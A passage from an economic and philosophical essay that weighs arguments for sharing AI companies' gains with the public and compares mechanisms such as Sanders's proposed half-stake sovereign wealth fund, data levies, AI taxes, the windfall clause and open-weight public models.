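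Another difference is that a model can compete with the people it learned from. A baker who follows an old recipe rarely puts its author out of work, but translators' work helped train the systems that now do much of their job. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) defends translators who distinguish contributing to humanity from contributing to one company's revenue. Universities and nonprofits have built translation models that speakers of small languages can download for free, and the paper compares work used this way to a contribution to a commons. It objects to companies that train on the same work and charge for access.

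Both differences are real, but they support a claim by particular people. If developers wronged translators, they owe the translators, not a retired miner who has never posted anything online. Sanders describes the knowledge both as something that spans generations and as something that companies have "essentially" stolen from millions of writers and artists. It's hard to say whom the companies robbed if nobody alive earned the knowledge, and if living people did earn it, they should be paid first. Most web text is recent, though much of what it conveys (grammar, arithmetic, the germ theory of disease) is inherited.

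A defender of the public's claim could argue that a payment to everyone is a rough substitute for billions of debts to individual contributors, because nobody can measure what one web page added to a model. This is a practical argument for a public fund, but the fund would overpay people who wrote nothing.

### Why not just let everyone use it?

A developer could agree that knowledge is a common inheritance and argue that it was therefore free to train on that knowledge. Henry George would have had some sympathy with this argument, since he opposed patents on the ground that everyone is free to use an idea.

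Land, unlike knowledge, is limited. Paine's farmer owed compensation because nobody else could farm the field once he had fenced it. Training a model on an article leaves the article available to everyone else, though AI harms the commons in other ways. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), gave the example of a researcher who makes a new drug from chemicals that anyone can buy. Even if he charges a high price, he hasn't made others worse off by using up something they needed.

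*Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) also starts from this shared inheritance, but argues that companies shouldn't restrict AI trained on public knowledge to people who can pay. It reasons that society already treats knowledge as something everyone should be able to access, since patents and copyrights expire and public libraries lend books to people who can't afford them. This argument supports a public claim to use models, not to own shares. Open-weight models and free chatbots partly meet that claim, although each use of a model costs money, which makes it more expensive to share than an old book.

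Equal freedom to use the web is also worth much more to some people than to others. Anyone may download the archive that supplied most of Olmo 3's training text, but hardly anyone can rent 100,000 GPUs. So a few companies can turn shared knowledge into income, which raises the question of how much of that income they deserve.

### What the developer adds

Under Paine's own rule, improvers keep the value of their improvements. AI developers supply skill and capital and take risks, as OpenAI's recent losses show. A public claim based on shared knowledge can therefore cover only the income left after paying for these contributions.

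The value of land is fairly easy to separate from the value of what is built on it. If a house costs 200 to build and sells for 300 with its plot, the plot is worth 100. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to build and run, including a normal profit, and any company may train on the same public text. If rivals can enter freely, competition brings revenue down to about $3 billion. Nothing is left over for the text, even though the model would be useless without it, and customers get the benefit through lower prices. If the developer's revenue is $5 billion, it must control something its rivals lack, such as scarce chips or a research lead.

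If we follow Henry George consistently, we should tax whatever is scarce. Nvidia would probably owe more than most AI developers, since much of its profit seems to be rent. Supporters of the public's claim can reply that scarce chips would earn far less if people hadn't written so much for models to train on, just as a city lot would earn little without the city. That seems right, and it is a good reason to tax rents along the whole chain, but not to single out the companies that trained the models.

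There is also historical reason to doubt that the first company to develop a technology deserves all the profits from it. Elisha Gray and Alexander Graham Bell both filed papers for a telephone at the patent office on the same day in 1876, and Antonio Meucci had announced a voice device five years earlier, so the telephone would have been invented without Bell. Several AI developers have also reached similar abilities within months of each other. The first company makes the technology available a few months sooner, which may be worth much less than its profits. But its competitors also paid for skill and equipment, and without the competition, the technology might not have been developed at all.

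### Which public?

Sanders writes that the wealth from AI must benefit humanity, but his fund would pay Americans. Half of Anthropic, at its listing price of $1.5 trillion, would be worth about $2,200 each if divided among Americans, or $90 each if divided among everyone in the world. A 5% annual return on those amounts would be about $110 and less than $5, respectively.

The argument from collective origin gives little reason to limit the claim to one country. A claim based on inheritance belongs to everyone, because arithmetic and writing didn't come from the United States. A claim based on contribution is uneven but still crosses borders, since the people who write in English include many Indians, Nigerians and Filipinos. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) accordingly denies that the country that hosts or taxes an AI company has the only legitimate claim to its profits,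 and treats the money one government can collect as a measure of what that government can afford to share.

Paine said his principle was general, though he did his calculations for England and expected each nation to have its own fund. National funds work for land because each country has its own territory. There is also a practical case for them, since governments can tax only the companies within their reach. American taxpayers did pay for much of the research behind AI, but that gives them a separate claim, based on public investment, which doesn't cancel anyone else's.

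Simon left justice between nations aside, but he noted that rich countries can help poor ones quite cheaply by exporting knowledge instead of goods. Publishing a model's weights would be one way to do that, though a poor country would still need the computers to run it.

### Reasons that don't depend on who made the knowledge

In the early 1600s, the Chamberlens, a London family of barber-surgeons, invented obstetric forceps, which could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the forceps secret for more than a century. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) use this example in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* to introduce their argument that everyone in the world has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. The secrecy would still look wrong even if the family had owed nothing to anyone else's knowledge, because it led to deaths.

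Shared knowledge is only one of the five grounds Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give for a public claim. Another is human rights. The 1948 Universal Declaration includes a right to "share in scientific advancement and its benefits", and people who lack food or medicine have a strong claim on a technology that could provide them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh admit that this claim ends once people's basic needs are met, and that AI isn't yet necessary to meet most of those needs.

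Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument from beneficence has no such limit. It holds that developers should do enormous good if they can do so at little cost to themselves. Frontier models cost billions, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that we should judge the cost against the size of the benefit. They acknowledge that some philosophers also count the absolute cost. The argument is therefore weakest for a company that is losing money.

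They also appeal to equality. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before age five as a child born in a rich country, and neither child did anything to deserve the difference. People who think such luck is unfair have a reason to spread the benefits of AI, regardless of who wrote the training data.

These reasons would still hold if developers changed how they train models. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself, without any human games. If later models learned most of their abilities from their own attempts, the claim based on shared knowledge would weaken, but a sick person's claim to a cure would not.

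Two of Sanders's three reasons for public ownership, which People's Policy Project (2026) lists separately, don't depend on the common origin of knowledge either. Besides payment for the content, he wants dividends for the public and voting shares that would let the government influence what companies do. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) adds an argument from harm, that executives who predict their products will destroy millions of livelihoods can hardly call a public stake unfair. That is a good answer to those executives, but it depends on their prediction being right.

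The common origin of knowledge has one advantage over need, equality and harm as a basis for the public's claim. It gives everyone the same claim, rich or poor, without requiring proof that AI has hurt them, so it suits a universal dividend particularly well. It helps much less if the main worry is domination, meaning that a few people could do as they liked with everybody else, because people can receive a dividend every year and still have no say over the company that pays it.

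## How could the gains be shared, and what would each method change?

Most proposals for sharing the gains from AI give people either income, as a dividend does, or control, as a voting share does, but not both. They also differ in who pays and who benefits.

| Method | Who pays | Who benefits | What it moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public fund with half the stock | Existing shareholders | Americans | Income and control |
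| Fund run by an AI company | That company's shareholders | Whoever the company chooses | Income |
| Payment for data | Developers and their customers | Authors and other suppliers of data | Income, plus some control if they bargain together |
| Taxes on profit, spending or computing | Owners or customers, depending on the tax | Residents of the taxing country | Income |
| Windfall clause (a promise to give away part of enormous profits) | Shareholders of companies that sign | Possibly everyone in the world | Income |
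| Public models and open weights | Taxpayers, or the developer that publishes | Users everywhere | Control over models, and income through lower prices |

### Half the stock

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), a Senate bill that Sanders introduced in June, would tax AI companies in shares instead of cash. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the center-right think tank American Action Forum, explains that a company with 100 shares would create 100 new ones and give them to the Treasury. The company would lose no money, but its existing shareholders would own half as much of it.

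The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual sales from AI data centers, computing equipment for AI, advanced robots, or models trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations. It would therefore cover both Anthropic and Nvidia, whose part of the supply chain seems to earn the most rent. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off their AI operations.

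The president would choose a seven-member commission from lists supplied by Congress. The commission would vote the public's shares and elect as many directors as those votes allowed. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this cost the other shareholders money. The Treasury would get half of every class of stock, including the classes that give founders extra votes. At SpaceX, Elon Musk's share of the votes would fall from 85.1% to about 43%, and the commission would hold 50%.

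### Would it pay $1,000 a person?

In its summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5% annual dividend could pay more than $1,000 to everyone in America. That dividend would total $350 billion a year, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million people.

One percentage point of all American income is about $310 billion a year, so the dividend would be worth slightly more than one point of labor's share. By Prakken's measure, labor's share of business income fell by eight points between 2000 and 2022, which at today's output is about $1.7 trillion a year, or nearly five times the dividend. Workers would get an extra point of labor's share mostly in proportion to their pay, whereas the dividend would give a child or a retired person as much as a surgeon.

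It is less clear where $350 billion in cash would come from. The bill doesn't allow payments that require the fund to sell its shares, so the companies would have to pay dividends. Private investors would own the other half of the stock and receive the same amount per share, bringing the total to $700 billion a year. Nvidia, with operating income of about $310 billion a year, could pay a large part of that if it spent little on anything else. Anthropic's part would be $75 billion at its listing price, but its adjusted operating income is about $7 billion a year, and OpenAI loses money.

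In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) points out that technology companies usually reinvest their profits and pay dividends at roughly a tenth of the rate Sanders assumes. Cameron concludes that the government would have to choose between cash and control, because raising much cash would require selling shares and giving up their votes. That seems right for Anthropic or OpenAI today, but it wouldn't hold for a company with large, stable profits, which can pay dividends for decades while the fund keeps its votes.

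Congress would also have to approve the payments, and could spend the money on health care, schools or housing instead of checks.

When reporters asked about unprofitable companies, Sanders said that the public can't lose money on shares it gets for free, as Munis (2026) reports in *'Make AI work for ordinary people'*. The Treasury would have paid nothing for the shares, but the dividend would shrink if their prices fell. Sanders also wants the public to be able to slow AI down, which would probably lower those prices. If the shares lost a third of their value, a 5% dividend would come to about $680 a person.

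### Investment, politics and moving abroad

The bill's treatment of new shares could do the most damage to investment. Whenever a company issued stock after the initial tax, even to pay its employees, it would have to give the Treasury an equal amount.

Suppose a company is worth 100, with half owned by the Treasury and half by private investors, and it sells new shares to raise 20 for a data center. If the data center is worth what it cost, the company is now worth 120. The rule keeps the Treasury's stake at half, so its value rises from 50 to 60. The new investors hold the 20 they paid for, which leaves the earlier private owners with 40 instead of 50. The earlier owners would break even only if the data center added 40 to the company's value, twice its cost. A company could avoid this by borrowing or investing its own profits, so the rule would hurt a loss-making developer such as OpenAI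 much more than Nvidia. Exempting shares sold for cash would fix most of the problem, but the public's stake would then drop below half as companies raised money.

American Action Forum worries more about politics. It expects companies to use their government directors to win contracts or lobby for rules that keep out new competitors. It also doubts that the bill's ban on coordinating rival companies would work when the government's directors on every board had the same goals. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a government that buys from AI companies, taxes them and investigates them can't stay neutral if it also owns part of them, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*.

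As safeguards, the bill would allow no more than four commissioners from one party, let the president dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, and require them to publish their votes every quarter. But since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal. A president who could replace the commissioners at will would control half the votes at every large American AI company, which would increase the danger of a takeover from inside the government.

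Companies might also try to leave the United States. In most cases, the bill would still treat a company that moved its legal home abroad as American if the same shareholders owned more than half of it, or if its managers and a significant part of its business stayed there. That would stop moves made only on paper. It wouldn't stop investors from funding a developer founded in Paris instead, and the United States would find it hard to collect shares from it.

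In June, Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill, which had no official cosponsors, as unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. However, *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (Diamant, 2026) reports that nearly seven in ten Americans surveyed in June by the research firm Verasight supported making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund. Support was still 64% when people learned that Sanders backed the idea. It might fall further if opponents told people that their pension funds own some of those shares.

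### Alaska and Norway

Sanders cites Alaska and Norway as precedents. Alaska began putting part of its oil revenue into a fund fifty years ago. The fund now holds more than $89 billion, about $120,000 per resident, and pays residents a yearly dividend. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. It varies partly because legislators set it each year and also use the fund's earnings for public services. An AI dividend that depended on Congress would also compete with public services for money.

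The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that Alaska's dividend has not reduced employment overall, though more people work part-time. Their finding is relevant to some people's fear that such payments would make recipients stop working.

Norway's fund has grown to well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen, according to Zuckerman. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund a year, nearly $12,000 per person at that size, through its ordinary budget rather than through checks to citizens.

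Norway raises much of its oil money through a 78% tax on oil companies' profits. The state also bears about the same share of their costs, because companies can deduct what they spend and get refunds for losses. A project worth doing without the tax is therefore usually worth doing with it. Sanders's bill would take a half stake in AI companies without paying half of what their investors spent to build them, and investors might reasonably wonder whether the government would do so again.

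Another difference, DeHaven notes, is that Alaska and Norway already owned or controlled the oil. Supporters of the collective-knowledge argument will reply that the public owns the resource here too. A government can avoid that dispute by charging for things it plainly controls. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund for Britain, which would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data helped a private AI project. Byrne, a member of Parliament, notes that another 315 data-center projects had applied for grid connections by July, according to the electricity regulator, and that Microsoft has been offered connection dates as late as 2033. Faster connections are therefore worth a lot to companies.

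A fund like this would probably raise much less than a 50% tax, at least at first, but it would be easier to defend as a trade. Byrne hopes it would also make the public less suspicious of AI. In a King's College London poll in May, 65% of the British public thought the economic benefits would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7% thought society would share them fairly.

### What the companies and the White House propose

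OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes, among other ideas, a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and could pay the returns to citizens. OpenAI calls these ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". The Decoder quotes its warning that the gains may concentrate "within a small number of firms like OpenAI". Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* calls the fund's mechanisms vague, and OpenAI does leave policymakers and companies to decide where the first money would come from.

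That decision largely determines whether the fund would share anything. If the government bought shares at the market price, the companies' owners would give up nothing. Zuckerman notes that the government would have to borrow the money because it runs a deficit. If it borrowed $1 trillion at 4.5% and the shares returned 7%, the public would gain $25 billion a year, or about $73 a person, but would bear the losses in bad years.

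OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a more definite proposal in 2021. Large companies would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year, and every adult would receive cash and stock. At that rate, half of a company would change hands in about 27 years, which would give investors much more time to adjust than Sanders's bill would. Altman told Sanders in June that the public should have equity in AI companies but that he couldn't support 50%. Cameron relays a July report that OpenAI had suggested a 5% government stake in several AI companies, and a later report that Altman had privately rejected the idea.

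President Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, without mentioning AI. In June 2026, he told reporters that making the public partners in the AI companies "would be a beautiful thing," according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. Stan (2026) wrote in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism for this existed. Munis reports that Trump's Commerce Secretary favors a wealth fund, while his Treasury Secretary would rather use the shares to fund Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. When asked in October about a national stake, Trump said only that he might do it.

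His administration has already taken stakes in Intel, US Steel and other companies through individual deals. Such deals can give a president influence over a company without the safeguards in Sanders's bill, and they give the public no right to a dividend.

Companies have also made promises. Musk has said he will give one SpaceX share to every child in America next year, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to its Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. After five such rises, the company would be worth about 7.6 times the baseline and the fund could own 15%.

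At the listing price, the first 5% is worth $75 billion. If the fund spent 5% of that each year, as American law requires of private foundations, it would have $3.75 billion, or about $11 per American. That would be a trivial universal dividend, but it is a large sum for charity. Anthropic mentions donations to nonprofits, payments to particular groups, and help for workers affected by AI. The founders' separate pledge to give away 80% of their equity is worth more, about $112 billion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

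The fund is a limited-liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so it has no minimum payout and has to disclose less than a foundation does. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) quotes Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, as saying the announcement "reflects more of an intention" than an act. Anthropic promised more details on governance later, but as described so far, Anthropic would decide who benefits, and nobody outside it would have a right to the money.

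### Paying for data

In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra, Jaron Lanier, Glen Weyl and two co-authors argued that companies should treat data at least partly as work, rather than just as a by-product of people's online lives that anyone who collects it may own. They argued that a few large buyers can get data for nothing because they face little competition for it, and that people would supply better data if someone paid them. They proposed more competition, unions of data suppliers, and regulation.

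Individual payments would be small, because so many people supplied the data. At last quarter's rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $107 billion a year. If they paid a tenth of that to a billion people who have written something online, each would get about $11. Paying by the word would spread the money less evenly. With 7.5 trillion words in the training text, the rate would be about a seventh of a cent a word, so someone with 1,000 words in the data would get about $1.40 a year and a blogger with 100,000 words would get about $140. People would get less in an open market, because many of them know the same things and a developer can do without any one of them.

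Vincent and colleagues want organizations that represent many information producers to bargain for them. Besides payment, these organizations could negotiate limits on what developers use the information for and require reports on how they use it, which would shift some control from developers to producers. In the United States, independent writers who agree on a price may be breaking antitrust law, so Vincent and colleagues ask regulators for a safe harbor. They doubt that regulation alone would work, because AI companies have so much political influence.

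Workers who can strike have an advantage over people who have already published their work. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023 and won rules that bar studios from requiring writers to use AI or using its output to reduce their credit. Studios must also tell writers when material they are given came from AI. Nobody had to measure what any script added to a model. The guild could withhold future scripts, but people can't withhold forum posts they published years ago. Customer-support agents are in a better position than those posters, because a company needs new chats to keep its tool up to date.

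A *levy* avoids both bargaining and measurement. Germany has charged makers of recording equipment since the 1960s to compensate musicians and authors for private copying, and collecting societies distribute the money. The legal scholar Martin Senftleben has proposed a similar charge on providers of generative AI to pay for social and cultural funds for human authors. In December 2025, a committee of the Indian government proposed letting developers train on any work they could lawfully access, in exchange for royalties based on their revenue. Because collecting societies need to know whom to pay, such schemes reach professional authors much better than they reach the people who answered questions on Stack Overflow. They redistribute income without limiting how developers use the work.

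### Taxing AI

Ordinary taxes can fund payments to people who never wrote anything, without a change in ownership. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested funding a basic income from taxes on "relevant companies" or higher taxes on capital gains if demand for labor falls permanently, according to Tech Defused's *Anthropic pledges $200 million to study AI's job and economic impact*. Anthropic ties its proposals to national unemployment of 5%, 10% and an "unprecedented" level, and proposes permanent revenue sharing only at the last. Unemployment may be a poor trigger, though, because in 2026 labor's share of American income reached a record low while most people who wanted a job had one.

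A tax on each use of AI can waste resources. Suppose AI does a task for $2 that a person does for $3. With a 50-cent tax, the firm still uses AI and the government collects 50 cents. With a $1.50 tax, the firm goes back to the person, the government collects nothing, and the task costs a dollar more than it needs to. Some people would consider keeping the worker's job worth the extra dollar, but the tax then slows automation instead of sharing its gains.

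A tax on rent does less harm, because rent is by definition income the company doesn't need in order to supply the product. If Nvidia needs only a 25% operating margin, about $190 billion of its income this year would be rent at last quarter's rate. Taxing half of that would raise about $96 billion, or $280 per American, and would take nothing from OpenAI, which has no profit. But nobody knows what margin Nvidia needs. If the government's estimate is too low, it also taxes the reward for designing the next chip.

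Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood study the longer run in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026). Most governments depend on taxes on wages and consumption. Korinek and Lockwood find that if AI replaces workers, consumption taxes could become the main source of revenue, since people who live on profits still spend money. Later, AI systems might use a growing share of resources themselves, for example to build more data centers, leaving human spending too small a tax base. Governments would then have to tax the AI systems, which Korinek and Lockwood compare to deciding how much to harvest from a growing stock, such as a forest.

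For example, suppose a stock of AI capital worth 100 would grow by 20% a year without tax. A yearly tax of 15% of the stock raises 15 at first and slows growth to 5%. A tax of 5% raises 5 at first, but the stock grows by 15% a year, and after about twelve years the lower tax brings in more each year. The best rate therefore depends on how long people are willing to wait, and someone who has just lost a job has good reason to prefer the higher tax.

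Capital can also move to countries that tax it less. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% on large companies' profits, but American companies won an exemption from its main rules in January 2026.

### The windfall clause

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the *windfall clause*, a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous compared with the world economy. In their illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

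With world output at about $115 trillion, the obligation starts once a company earns $115 billion a year. Anthropic would owe nothing today. Nvidia, which earns about $310 billion, would owe roughly $2 billion. A company that earned 2% of world output, or $2.3 trillion, would owe about $240 billion, or close to $30 per person worldwide.

Companies might sign because the promise costs them almost nothing unless they become richer than any company in history. For the same reason, it wouldn't affect how income is distributed now. It also doesn't change who has control, so by the time a payment came due, the company might be powerful enough to ignore the contract. Anthropic's fund has a similar rising scale, but it starts paying earlier and lets the board decide on the increases.

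### Public models and open weights

Governments could also share the technology itself. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, a language model whose weights, training data and code are open to everyone. A public model like this gives people some control, since anyone with enough chips can run, study or change it. Users gain through lower prices rather than a dividend.

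In the earlier example, a model cost $3 billion to train and $2 per task to run, so a private developer had to charge $5 per task to break even on a billion tasks. If a government trained an equally good model and gave it away, competition would push the price toward $2. Users would save $3 billion, the same amount taxpayers would have spent on training. The public would gain overall if lower prices led people to use the model more, or if the private developer had been charging well above $5. The chip maker would earn as much as before.

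Governments would have to spend far more than Switzerland has to match the most advanced models, and spend it again for each new generation. They could instead require or pay private developers to publish their models' weights after a year or two, much as patents expire. Anyone could then run the models, including people with harmful aims, and the developers couldn't withdraw them.

Open weights reach contributors abroad, whom national dividends leave out. Sanders's fund would pay nothing to the support agents in the Philippines whose chats trained their company's AI tool, or to an Indian programmer with a thousand answers on Stack Overflow. They could all use a free model if they could afford the computing. Under the windfall clause, they could receive cash, but only if some company became extraordinarily profitable.

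A country would have trouble combining free, open models with public ownership of the companies that sell private ones. Every good open model lowers the price those companies can charge, which lowers the value of their shares. A government that owned half of those shares and had promised voters a yearly check would have a financial reason to keep open models off the market.
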